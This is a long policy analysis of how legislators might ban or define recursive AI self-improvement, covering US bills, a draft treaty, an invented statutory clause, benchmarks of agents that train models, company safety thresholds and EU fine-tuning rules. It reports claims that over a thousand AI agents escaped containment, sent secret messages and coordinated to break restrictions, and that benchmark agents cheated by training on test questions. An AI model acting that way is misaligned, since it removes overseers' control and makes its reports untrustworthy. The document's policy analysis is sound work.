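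A single-subject bill could avoid some of the arguments over the larger one, such as whether the country needs another Cabinet department. But when the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. As Reason points out, that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. If the single-subject bill borrowed the first precursor characteristic, it would still ban capable systems. To ban recursive self-improvement in the ordinary sense, it would need new wording about what people may not do.

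The idea of banning superintelligence also has supporters in Britain. In September, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in both countries. A ban in either country would require somebody to decide how capable a system has become. It would apply to an autonomous loop only once the loop had produced, or was clearly intended to produce, a superintelligent system. That may be too late for a country worried about the early rounds of the loop.

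### Banning a subject of research

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the nonprofits that Khanna consulted, proposes a draft treaty that would limit the amount of computing used in training and ban certain kinds of research. The ban would cover research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The treaty would bind the governments that joined it, and they would have to pass laws to bind companies and individuals.

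The limit on training shows that a rule can use a compute threshold without being developer-based. Unlike SB 53, it forbids an act. No one may train a model with more than a certain number of operations, even if they have never trained one before. The limit works poorly for autonomous training because many training runs are small. If it counted each run separately, a loop could make hundreds of small changes to an existing model without coming near the limit. If it also counted the original training, even the first small change could be illegal when the downloaded model was already above the limit.

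The research ban is meant to delay the discovery of better algorithms, which gradually weaken any fixed limit on compute. It would do so if governments could enforce it.

However, this rule bans research on a subject, regardless of who does it or how. A mathematician who worked out a better training method with a pencil could break it, and so could a team of human engineers. An autonomous loop would often break it too, since its purpose is usually to find improvements, but the automation would be irrelevant to the offence. A legislature that wanted to stop machines from doing this research while leaving people free to do it would need a narrower rule. One that thought the discoveries themselves were dangerous would prefer the broader ban, and would then have to defend a restriction on human inquiry in court.

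### Monitoring without a ban

Congress could also begin by finding out how much AI research AI systems are doing. Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act for this purpose. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from his office, presents the bill as a direct response to the employees' letter of July 2026. The bill would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, to track how far AI systems carry out research on later models by themselves. CAISI's pre-release tests would have to measure this ability directly.

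The bill would also let federal evaluators ask developers for their internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work the systems completed without human review. This request is closer to the definition of an autonomous loop than anything in the proposed bans, because it separates work that people check from work that they do not. A year or two of such figures could help a legislature decide where to set a limit. But evaluators would request the figures through testing agreements with developers, so they would get figures from the leading laboratories but hardly any from people who download models.

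### The case for a ban

The sponsors of the Senate bill argue mainly from recent accidents. A 3 September press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged cases in which their AI escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. It adds that the public learned in July that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had found their own way onto the internet, sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

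These serious containment failures support the claim that companies cannot always control what they have built. They are weaker evidence about successor training, because none of the incidents, as the sponsors describe them, involved an AI system training another. All of them happened at large companies, so they support strict rules for those companies at least as well as they support a ban on everyone. The link to self-improvement is a reasonable inference, because a company that can lose track of a thousand agents for two weeks could also lose track of agents training new models.

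The sponsors' other main argument is that voluntary promises have failed. Meta and OpenAI had said they would stop development if their systems became too dangerous to operate, and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. According to the sponsors, none of them has taken meaningful steps to keep these promises. Casar told reporters that letting companies act on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". This is a good argument for binding law, but not for any particular kind. SB 53 already requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and a legislature could go further and set the content of those frameworks itself.

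Some people inside the industry want the stronger measure. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems team, who supported the bill because he thought superintelligence could go either extremely right or extremely wrong. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Banning some harmless systems looks like a small loss to anyone who agrees with Scholz, but someone who thinks the danger is remote will care much more about the lost research.

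### What the critics say

Reason objects that the Senate bill would punish people for what a system could do rather than for harm it has done. A supporter can answer that waiting for harm makes no sense if the first great harm might be irreversible, and that laws on dangerous materials already work this way. That is a sufficient answer to the general objection, but it does not show that the bill's list of traits is a good one. Almost any chatbot can deceive somebody in some circumstances, and safety researchers sometimes train small models to deceive to learn how to detect deception. Unless the bill limits that trait by degree or purpose, it could forbid some of the safety research its supporters most want.

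The magazine's more damaging point is that the sponsors, when they introduced the bill, wrote that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If that is true in the sense the bill intends, the leading companies' current systems already have a forbidden characteristic, and the bill would outlaw them immediately. The sponsors could reply that they always meant to stop the most advanced systems, or that a press release uses "automate" more loosely than a statute should. The first reply implies a law that would take widely used products off the market, while the second implies one that would leave current models alone until they can do all of the research themselves. Members of Congress would need to know which law they were voting for.

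Another objection is that a pause in one country would hand the lead to its rivals. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. President Trump said the same week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, but the American pause would not depend on them. Supporters can point out that Trump also described the United States as far ahead of China, and argue that a country with a large lead can delay somewhat without losing it. But the pause has no fixed length. It would last until the new department had opened and written its rules, and nobody can be sure the lead would last that long.

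Even some advocates of regulation think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". A licence requirement for particular uses or the monitoring bill might fit that description.

The table compares the American proposals as their sponsors and the press have described them.

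| Proposal | Who is bound | Trigger | Forbidden act | Mental element | Exemption | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5493: superintelligence ban | Any person or entity | What the system can do | Developing or deploying it | Recklessness is enough for criminal penalties | None in the sponsors' summary | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" |
| S. 5493: precursor ban | Any person | What the system can do | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying it | Recklessness is enough for criminal penalties | None reported | Criminal penalties |
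| S. 5493: pause | Developers of advanced AI | Developing an advanced system before federal rules exist | Continuing development; later, deploying without approval | Recklessness is enough for criminal penalties | Less advanced systems | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" |
| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Not reported for the ban; the agency would focus on four companies | What the model does | Recursive self-improvement, or a model changing its own controls | Knowledge, for unauthorised deployment | Activity that the agency approves once safeguards exist | Criminal penalties for unauthorised deployment and for employees who disable safeguards |
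| Casar's "skinny bill" (proposed) | Not announced | RSI, with no separate definition yet | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | CAISI, and developers through their testing agreements | Federal monitoring and testing of frontier models | None | None | None reported | None reported |

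## Can the forbidden loop be defined precisely enough?

Members of Congress have not yet published a definition of the forbidden loop that researchers could check their work against. The clause below, invented for illustration, shows what one might look like.

> No person shall knowingly run a process in which:
> (a) an AI system decides what training to carry out, and launches it;
> (b) the training produces a successor;
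> (c) a round begins without a human having approved it;
> (d) the process uses the successor to produce the next one; and
> (e) the process as a whole uses more than X operations in any 30 days.

A "successor" here is a general-purpose model with newly trained parameters that the process keeps for later use. A "round" starts with a decision about what to train and ends at the next such decision.

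The ban applies only when all five conditions hold, so each condition narrows it. Paragraph (a) lets people automate training they have planned themselves. Without it, the clause would cover a company that retrains its chatbot every night from a fixed script, because each night's model is the starting point for the next and nobody approves the individual runs. Paragraph (b) limits the ban to models that might take part in further AI research. If a legislature dropped it, a hospital could not let an agent keep retraining a program that reads X-rays.

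Under paragraph (c), a researcher may let an agent propose and launch a training run if the researcher approves it first. Without (c), the rule would forbid AI systems from running this kind of training even under close supervision. Paragraph (d) excludes from the rule a firm that has an agent fine-tune a model overnight and then gives the result to its customers. Paragraph (e) excludes small experiments, such as a student's loop on a toy model. Because (e) counts the whole process rather than each run, it avoids the problem that many small runs pose for the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

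The word "uses" in paragraph (d) is ambiguous. It could mean that the new model takes over as the agent that decides on the next round, or only that the same agent trains again starting from the new model. The narrow wording tested below is the invented clause with (d) limited to the first meaning. The broad wording is "No person shall run an automated process that repeatedly improves an AI system without human approval of each round."

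### Training that already runs without a person

A hyperparameter is a setting that somebody normally fixes before training, such as the learning rate. Software can search for good values by training many trial models and comparing their scores. Architecture search does the same for the model's design, such as its number of layers. The search program may be a few lines of code that try values at random, or a neural network trained to make good proposals. Both kinds of search improve a model repeatedly without anyone approving each trial, so the broad wording covers them. The narrow wording does not, because the trial models have no role in selecting what to try next.

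A model can also learn from its own outputs. It writes many answers to each question, a checking program keeps the correct ones, and the software trains the model on those before the process repeats. Reinforcement learning with automatic grading is similar but faster. A program or another model grades each batch of attempts, the software adjusts the weights, and the adjusted model produces the next batch. A single run may contain thousands of these cycles, without a person approving each one.

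A broad ban would therefore stop the ordinary production of chatbots. Toner and colleagues found that AI researchers use language models as judges on a massive scale, to filter training data, to grade solutions and in safety training. The narrow wording permits these uses as long as people choose the tasks, the grader and the length of the run, but only because of how it defines a round. If a prosecutor could count every adjustment of the weights as a new round, the law would cover much more.

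Some agents improve without training any model. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI described in 2025, rewrites its own scaffold, the program that gives a language model tools and manages its steps. It tests each rewritten version on programming tasks and builds further changes on the promising ones. The language model's weights stay the same, yet the system's score on one software repair benchmark rose from 20% to 50%. The narrow wording does not cover this system. Legislators could extend it to scaffolds, but an agent might then need a human signature to edit its own instructions file after a mistake.

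### Agents that train other models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the forbidden conduct. It measured how well AI agents can do post-training, the stage that turns a model that has only had its first training into a useful assistant. The agent receives a base model, one target test, internet access and ten hours on a single H100 data-centre chip. It gets no starter code, data or recommended settings, so it has to find or write the training data, choose a method, run the training and submit a model. It may not train on the test questions or submit a different model, and a language model checks for cheating.

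The benchmark pairs each of four small base models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B) with each of seven tests, for 28 combinations. The tests cover mathematics, science, programming, function calling, creative writing and health advice. The overall score is a weighted average that gives more weight to tests where the developers' own post-training brought smaller gains.

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make Gemma-3-4B better at writing short Python programs. Claude wrote a training program and started on about 203,000 examples, but the training timed out after nearly six hours, 38% of the way through. Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained again. It then found that a missing file had stopped the test from loading, and used its remaining time to train once more on 30,000 examples. Gemma's score rose from 0% to 37.3% in nine hours and 20 minutes. Using Claude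 cost $4.62, and ten hours on the chip cost up to about $30.

In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2% overall. The base models scored 7.5% before any post-training, and the versions that their makers had post-trained scored 51.1%. Eight months later, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 36.23% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.02% for a new system in which separate agents propose a change, carry it out and judge its effect, altering one component at a time. The best result now closed 72% of the gap between the base models and the makers' versions, up from 36% in March. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they trained each model for a single test while the makers wanted models that were good at many things.

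These agents meet the first three conditions of the invented clause. They decide on the training and launch it, the result is a new general-purpose model, and nobody approves the runs. But the trained model never becomes the agent, and the scale is tiny. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual for training, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ in ten hours. All 28 combinations come to about 10²¹. A floor of 10²² would leave room for ten full evaluations a month, or fewer once the agents' own computing is included. But a legislature would be guessing at the number, because the benchmark doesn't show where a harmless loop becomes a dangerous one.

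*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a step towards closing the loop. RSI-Dojo produces many post-training tasks and records agents carrying them out, and a model can learn from those records to do post-training itself. The narrow wording would not apply while researchers decide what to do with the records, but it would apply if that model then trained its own replacement, unattended and on a large enough scale, and the replacement took over.

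The two readings of paragraph (d) give different results for a system that automates safety training. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that works in rounds. In each round, it attacks a model to find prompts that make it misbehave, then tries out training recipes against those attacks. It promotes the version with the largest safety gain, provided that version still follows instructions and does not refuse too many harmless requests. The promoted version becomes the target of the next round. The average success rate of an attack method not included in the training fell from 86.01% to 31.45% across four models. Only the target model changes between rounds, while the search procedure stays the same, so there is no takeover. If (d) also covered starting points, a large enough version of this research would be illegal. An exemption for safety work might help, but someone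 could use much the same system to select models by a measure other than safety.

| Practice | Narrow wording | Broad wording |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter or architecture search | Not covered: trial models decide nothing | Covered |
| Repeated training on a model's own outputs | Not covered: people plan the training | Covered |
| Reinforcement learning with automatic grading | Not covered: people plan the training | Covered |
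| Darwin Gödel Machine | Not covered: no newly trained parameters | Covered |
| PostTrainBench agents and TrainExplorer | Not covered: the trained model never becomes the agent | Covered if the agent makes repeated attempts |
| ReSI | Not covered: only the target model changes | Covered |
| Unattended loop in which each new model takes over, above the floor | Covered | Covered |
| The same loop on one graphics card | Not covered: below the floor | Covered |

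The narrow wording would not restrict any published system in the table, which also makes it easy to avoid. A company could stay within the law with one human decision a month. It could use last month's model to run every round while it trained better and better models, then have an employee formally designate the best of them as the new agent.

Extending (d) to starting points would close most of that gap, and as long as (a) stays in place, the rule would not cover reinforcement learning that people have planned. It would still miss TrainExplorer, which carries a training recipe and notes on what worked from one round to the next. A drafter could add recipes to the clause, but it would then come close to covering any agent that tunes settings overnight. Extending (d) only to starting points seems the best compromise, provided researchers can get a licence for work like ReSI.

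### How much approval is enough?

If a loop takes ten minutes a round, it runs 144 rounds a day, and a researcher who spent 15 minutes on each proposal would need 36 hours to review one day's worth. Either the loop slows to the pace of its reviewers, which may be what the legislature wanted, or reviewers approve proposals without reading them.

European data protection law has already dealt with nominal sign-offs. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts certain decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing. Data protection authorities have advised that a token gesture by a human is not enough, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, when it held that an automated credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even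 though the lender formally decides. By the same reasoning, a court could disregard approval from someone who had accepted thousands of an agent's proposals and never refused one.

A statute would do better to define approval in advance than to leave its meaning to a criminal trial. It could define approval as a recorded decision by a named person who has the power to refuse and has seen the proposed change, its purpose and the results of the previous round. It would also have to allow approval in batches, so that an agent could try ten learning rates without ten signatures. Each batch would need limits, such as a fixed purpose, fixed data and a maximum number of runs, so that a manager could not approve a year of work described only as "improving the model".

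Even careful reviewers may not understand what they approve. Toner and colleagues report that researchers already struggle to fully understand the outputs of current systems, and that faster research would leave less time for review. A reviewer may also depend on the agent's own summary. Even when the review was poor, a record of approval would help a court by showing who was responsible.

### Small changes and uncertain gains

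A definition of "successor" that required changes to the original weights would be easy to evade. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that the agent in the Gemma run used, leaves those weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, so the invented clause refers to newly trained parameters. The law also cannot require the new model to descend from the old one, because an agent can train a model from scratch on another model's outputs. Counting every saved copy would make the definition too broad, since one training run may save dozens. The clause therefore counts only copies that the process keeps for later use, although a defendant could argue about what "keeps" means.

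The invented clause does not mention improvement. If the offence required an improvement, the same loop would be legal or illegal depending on whether it worked. Small gains are also hard to tell from luck. Over three runs, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 41.0% on a test of school mathematics, with a standard deviation of 19.3 points. Scores can also rise through cheating. Rank and colleagues caught some agents training on the test questions and others submitting a model that somebody else had already post-trained. A model may also get better at one task while getting worse at others.

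A legislature could add a purpose requirement to the other conditions, but could not rely on it alone. Prosecutors could often prove from the instructions to the agent that a person wanted a better model, but most ordinary research has the same purpose, so the requirement would not distinguish it from a dangerous loop.

### Could legislators borrow the companies' own thresholds?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each tried to specify when automated AI research calls for extra precautions. Their thresholds are based on capabilities and appear in voluntary safety frameworks that the companies can rewrite.

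Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, so that two years of 2018–2024 progress are compressed into one. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that this refers to progress in AI capabilities overall, not the productivity of its researchers. On Cotra's reasoning, overall progress is much harder to double than productivity. The company reports no further change to this threshold in its notes on later versions of the policy, up to May 2026. An earlier threshold was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. In February the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that earlier threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

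OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development as well as before release for models at its "Critical" level. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* quotes the two alternative tests for reaching that level through self-improvement. One is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The other is a pace of progress, sustained for several months, at which a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. If a model meets either test, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

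The article objects that the speed test comes too late, because six months at five times the old pace amounts to two and a half years of progress, which it rounds up to three. It adds that the framework does not define a generational improvement, and that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator when OpenAI assessed GPT-5.5. It would rather have OpenAI halt once an independent body finds that models succeed half the time at tasks that take people two months. This threshold is easier to test, though the article concedes that two months is somewhat arbitrary. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, so the present tests may not last.

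Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets critical levels for research abilities that could reduce society's capacity to manage AI risks. The company may judge whether a model has reached one of these levels partly from the company's own success in speeding up research. Once a model reaches one, the framework requires protective measures for external release and high-risk internal use, but only adequate security for the weights during further development. A closed training loop could count as either high-risk internal use or further development, and the classification would determine whether the protective measures are required. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April version, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

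None of these would work as the definition of a crime. The speed tests compare a company's progress to its earlier rate, and a person who has just downloaded a model has no earlier rate. Even for Anthropic, a court could not be confident which side of the line the company was on, because the confidence interval around METR's estimate includes a doubling. The estimate also uses a different baseline.

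The thresholds could still trigger duties for large developers. For example, stricter rules might begin when an independent body finds that progress has doubled. Anthropic's threshold is the most usable for this because it is a single number and the company has explained what it measures.

### Conduct or outcome

Some campaigners would ban any AI development that could lead to human extinction. The legal objection is that a ban has to apply before the harm occurs, so it must describe something people can observe beforehand. The campaigners' ban could in principle apply early, but a court would then have to rule on a scientific prediction that experts dispute. Controls on nuclear weapons and missiles use measurable quantities instead. The International Atomic Energy Agency plans its inspections around 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and the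 main export controls on missiles are strictest for those that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

Supporters of a ban can reply that courts routinely apply vague terms. Juries decide whether a driver was reckless, or whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, without a numerical threshold. A vague rule may even deter more, because a company cannot design a process that stops just short of it. Precise rules can also miss their purpose. The 1994 US assault weapons ban defined many of the banned weapons by features such as bayonet mounts and folding stocks, and manufacturers removed those features and kept selling similar rifles.

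Defenders of precise wording answer that society can absorb a wrong verdict in a murder trial but might not survive one failure to stop a dangerous AI system. They add that vague rules deter best when people fear prison, while a large company facing only a fine may treat the fine as a business expense. These are good reasons for heavy penalties and early intervention, but they do not show that a precise rule would prohibit the right activities. A vague rule with heavy penalties would also deter harmless researchers, and it might raise constitutional problems.

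Defining the offence by measured acceleration has a further problem. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models when gains in AI research build on themselves. The condition depends on

R = χa/σ

where a is how strongly a small gain in AI research ability raises later research productivity, χ is the share of that effect that survives testing, review and integration into the next system, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below. Suppose a is 0.8 and σ is 0.5. If half the effect survives, R is 0.8. If better testing raises the share to three quarters, R becomes 1.2, although the model is no more capable than before.

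When R is just above 1, growth is so slow that it looks like ordinary progress. A company with R below 1 can also progress quickly by buying more computing power. A law that waited for visible acceleration could therefore act too late against one company and wrongly against another. This is a theoretical model, and nobody can yet measure R from a company's records, but the timing problem would arise in any process that compounds slowly at first.

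The model also counts against the invented clause. R can exceed 1 while people remain closely involved, if they review and integrate the AI's work efficiently. Shared improvements can also raise R above 1 for a group of laboratories when none of them would exceed 1 alone. A rule against unattended loops would miss both cases. It would preserve human oversight better than it would limit speed. A legislature worried mainly about speed would also need to limit computing power or the number of rounds.

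Whatever conduct a legislature chose to forbid, it could let a regulator update the description as methods change. It could also follow tax law's approach to avoidance and cover processes arranged mainly to avoid the rule, for example by appointing a new agent each month. Fines or the loss of a licence would suit that provision better than prison, because people cannot always predict how a court will judge their purpose.

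## How would each approach treat a researcher who fine-tunes a foreign open-weight model?

The university researcher could fine-tune the Chinese model by hand (version A), let an agent tune the settings of one approved run (B), leave a closed loop running (C), or run the loop and publish the result (D). The compute-threshold laws would impose almost no requirements on the researcher in any of these versions. The Senate's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493, could make the researcher a criminal in all four. Only activity-based rules would treat fine-tuning by hand (A) differently from running a closed loop (C).

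### How much computing does the researcher use?

Training the example's model took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is close to the estimate for a real open-weight model, Kimi K2, released in July 2025 by the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot reported 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens for Kimi K2, which gives an estimate of 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

It would also be easy to get the legal answer wrong for Kimi K2 by using its total of about a trillion parameters, when the calculation for a model like this one should use only the active parameters. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the approximation C ≈ 6PD, where P is the total number of parameters, for some "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Using Kimi K2's total in that formula would give 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than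 nine times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

A hundred rounds of fine-tuning the example's model, each on 100 million tokens, take 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1/1,500 of the original training. The Commission's hardware formula converts this into time on real chips:

N × L = C / (H × U)

Here N is the number of chips, L is the time each one runs, H is a chip's peak speed and U is the share of that speed that training achieves. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations a second. At 40% utilisation, a hundred rounds take about 1,350 chip-hours, or 42 hours on 32 chips. At $3 per chip-hour, they cost about $4,000.

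That covers only the training. Generating text needs only the forward pass, about 64 billion operations per token for this model. Suppose the agent writes its own training data and keeps one example in ten. To get 100 million tokens, it has to write a billion, which takes 6.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, more than three times as many as the training. Reading and writing another 50 million tokens to plan and check each round would add 3 × 10¹⁸. Including training, a round then takes 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. A hundred rounds take 8.6 × 10²¹, which is still only 1/330 of what the Chinese company used.

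### Does the researcher inherit the developer's compute?

The training compute of the model in the example is 3% of the 10²⁶-operation threshold in California, New York and Illinois, and a hundred rounds of fine-tuning would add little to it. The model is not a frontier model, so the researcher is not a frontier developer and has no duties under any version of these laws.

If the Chinese company had instead used 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the researcher would be in the same position as the company in the earlier example that fine-tuned a frontier model with 10²¹ operations. The Chinese company's compute would count toward the fine-tuned model's total but probably would not be attributed to the researcher.

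If a court took the opposite view, a researcher who published the weights would owe a transparency report in version D, because publication makes the model available to third parties. In the other versions, the main duty would be to report critical safety incidents. The usual penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which would protect a researcher acting alone. But some large universities exceed that threshold, and a court might treat the university as the developer because it employs the researcher and owns the cluster. The university might then need a full safety framework. In that case, New York's exemption for academic research would have some practical value, since a university can download a frontier model without paying to train one.

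A legislature can write an explicit rule for fine-tuning. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, set a separate threshold for it. The bill's final text, which *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* reproduces, covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The researcher would need about 1.5 million rounds to reach the operations threshold.

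### The EU's one-third test

The AI Act does not specify when a person who modifies a model becomes its provider. Under the Commission's test, a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change. In the example, a third is 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 50,000 rounds and about $2 million of chip time.

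For a model without systemic risk, the guidelines count only computing that contributes directly to parameter updates. This excludes the computing used for generating synthetic data and for the agent's planning, which made up more than three quarters of the larger total above. It arguably also excludes discarded rounds, since they contribute nothing to the final model's parameters.

The count is broader for models with systemic risk. It includes the computing used to generate unpublished synthetic data, even samples that the developer discards. It excludes computing that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research that leads to a better training method. In a closed loop, the agent learns those lessons, so on a literal reading an automated laboratory would have to count exploratory runs that a human laboratory could ignore. The Commission may not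 have intended this, but it is one of the few places where the EU rules treat automated research differently from human research.

A researcher who doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model, and cannot estimate it, faces a lower threshold. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or 3.3 × 10²². The researcher would pass it after about 1,700 rounds, at a cost of roughly $70,000, which a well-funded university group could afford. A foreign company that kept its token count secret could therefore make the threshold for becoming a provider nearly thirty times lower. If the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP.

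Passing the one-third test creates duties only if the provider also places the model on the EU market. In versions A, B and C, the model never leaves the university. Article 2 of the Act also excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as research on models before they reach the market. Neither exclusion depends on how closely anyone supervises the work, so both cover the closed loop as well as fine-tuning by hand.

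Version D is harder because it is unclear whether a university's free release counts as part of a commercial activity. Uploading weights to a public repository can place a model on the market even when the download is free, but only if the supply is part of such an activity. A footnote in the guidelines suggests the Commission might be lenient. When it set its 10²³ threshold for general-purpose models, it disregarded several smaller models because academic groups or research non-profits had trained them purely for research, and it considered them unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

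Even a researcher who passed the one-third test and published commercially would have few duties, and these would cover only the modification. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is also exempt from writing technical documentation, unless the model has systemic risk. The researcher would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the data used in the modification, but neither would give the Commission much information about how the loop worked or whether anyone had supervised it.

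The researcher's position is less secure if the loop works well. The underlying standard is a significant change in capabilities, and compute is only an indicator of that. A loop that greatly improved the model with 2 × 10²¹ operations would meet the standard. The guidelines call for case-by-case assessment and are not binding. But the Commission's own FAQ says that modifiers become providers "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute, and fining a researcher who had relied on that would be hard to justify.

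Publication also lets modifiers build on one another's work. If five people in turn each add 30% to the compute of the model they download, the total grows 3.7 times, to about 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the systemic-risk threshold, yet none of the five has passed the one-third test. The Commission's earlier consultation document would have covered the fifth person. As Hacker and Holweg (2025) explain in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, it also made a modifier a provider if the combined compute crossed 10²⁵ FLOP for the first time. They approved of this rule because it stopped companies from avoiding duties by splitting development among several actors, but the final guidelines do not contain it.

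The model's foreign origin matters only if the Chinese company had clearly excluded the EU from its distribution. In that case, the Commission would treat anyone who integrated the model into an AI system and put that system on the EU market as the model's provider, without applying the one-third test. A researcher who published the weights together with a working agent program might qualify as a provider this way, but again only if the release was commercial.

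### Proposals to regulate people who modify models

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, examine this gap for the EU and the UK. They argue that modifiers can undo the safety work that the law requires of original developers, because removing a model's safety training is cheap and leaves most of its abilities intact. Modifiers can also make a model more capable. The paper cites research in which most of the post-training techniques tested improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many improved them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

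A fivefold gain would make the example's model perform like one trained with 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while its official total stayed at 2.9 × 10²⁴. Gains on one benchmark may not carry over to other tasks, so such a gain would not prove that the modified model is as dangerous as a larger one. Williams and colleagues also found surprisingly few verified cases in which a modified model had caused harm, perhaps because it is hard to prove that the modification was responsible.

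One remedy is to regulate modifiers directly, for example by requiring them to test the modified model. A regulator could then act against the person who made the dangerous change. But the law would cover a huge and varied group. Williams and colleagues note that the public model library Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models, many apparently modified versions of others. Compliance would cost start-ups proportionately more than large companies, and some modifiers would ignore the rules because they expected nobody to check.

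Lawmakers could instead require the original developer to guard against later changes by restricting fine-tuning or checking customers' identities. But developers might respond by forbidding modification altogether or storing users' conversations for long periods. Many of these measures are also impractical for open-weight models. In the example, the Chinese company does not know the researcher exists and cannot take back the weights.

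The lightest option is to clarify how existing liability law applies and publish voluntary guidance. This costs little, but liability arises only after someone is harmed, and the victim would have to prove that a careless modification caused the harm. Williams and colleagues recommend guidance now and duties on original developers to plan for modifications. They would regulate modifiers directly only if those measures proved insufficient.

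Their sketch of direct regulation covers someone who modifies a model only if the law already regulates the original model. The modifier must also have knowingly weakened the model's safeguards or have another reason to believe that the change could create unacceptable risk. A modifier who meets these conditions would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable. Under the American thresholds, the researcher in the example would have no obligations, because the original model is too small. If the original model were above 10²⁶ and the law covered its developer, version C would probably be covered, since the researcher is trying to make a powerful model better at AI research. Version A could also be covered if the researcher had the same aim.

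This is a sensible way to stop modifiers from undermining existing rules, and most modifiers would have no paperwork. It does much less to address a model that starts below the threshold and becomes dangerous through modification, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge could happen.

Hacker and Holweg worry more about small changes. Even brief fine-tuning can cause "emergent misalignment", in which a model's behaviour changes widely and unexpectedly. Somebody could train a powerful model on hate speech using far less than a third of its original compute. But if the law treated every fine-tuned model as substantially modified until tests showed otherwise, many small companies could not afford the tests. Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third compute threshold and add "consequence scanning", a structured review of what might go wrong because of the change. A modifier who exceeded the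 threshold, or whose review revealed major risks, would become a provider.

Consequence scanning suits version A better than version C. In version A, the researcher works by hand and knows the data and purpose of each run beforehand. In version C's closed loop, the agent chooses them after the researcher has left, so the researcher can review only the loop's goal and limits. A careful reviewer would probably object to an open-ended instruction to get better at AI research. But a finding of major risk would only make the researcher a provider, and most of a provider's duties apply only when a model is on the market. The proposal would therefore affect version D much more than version C.

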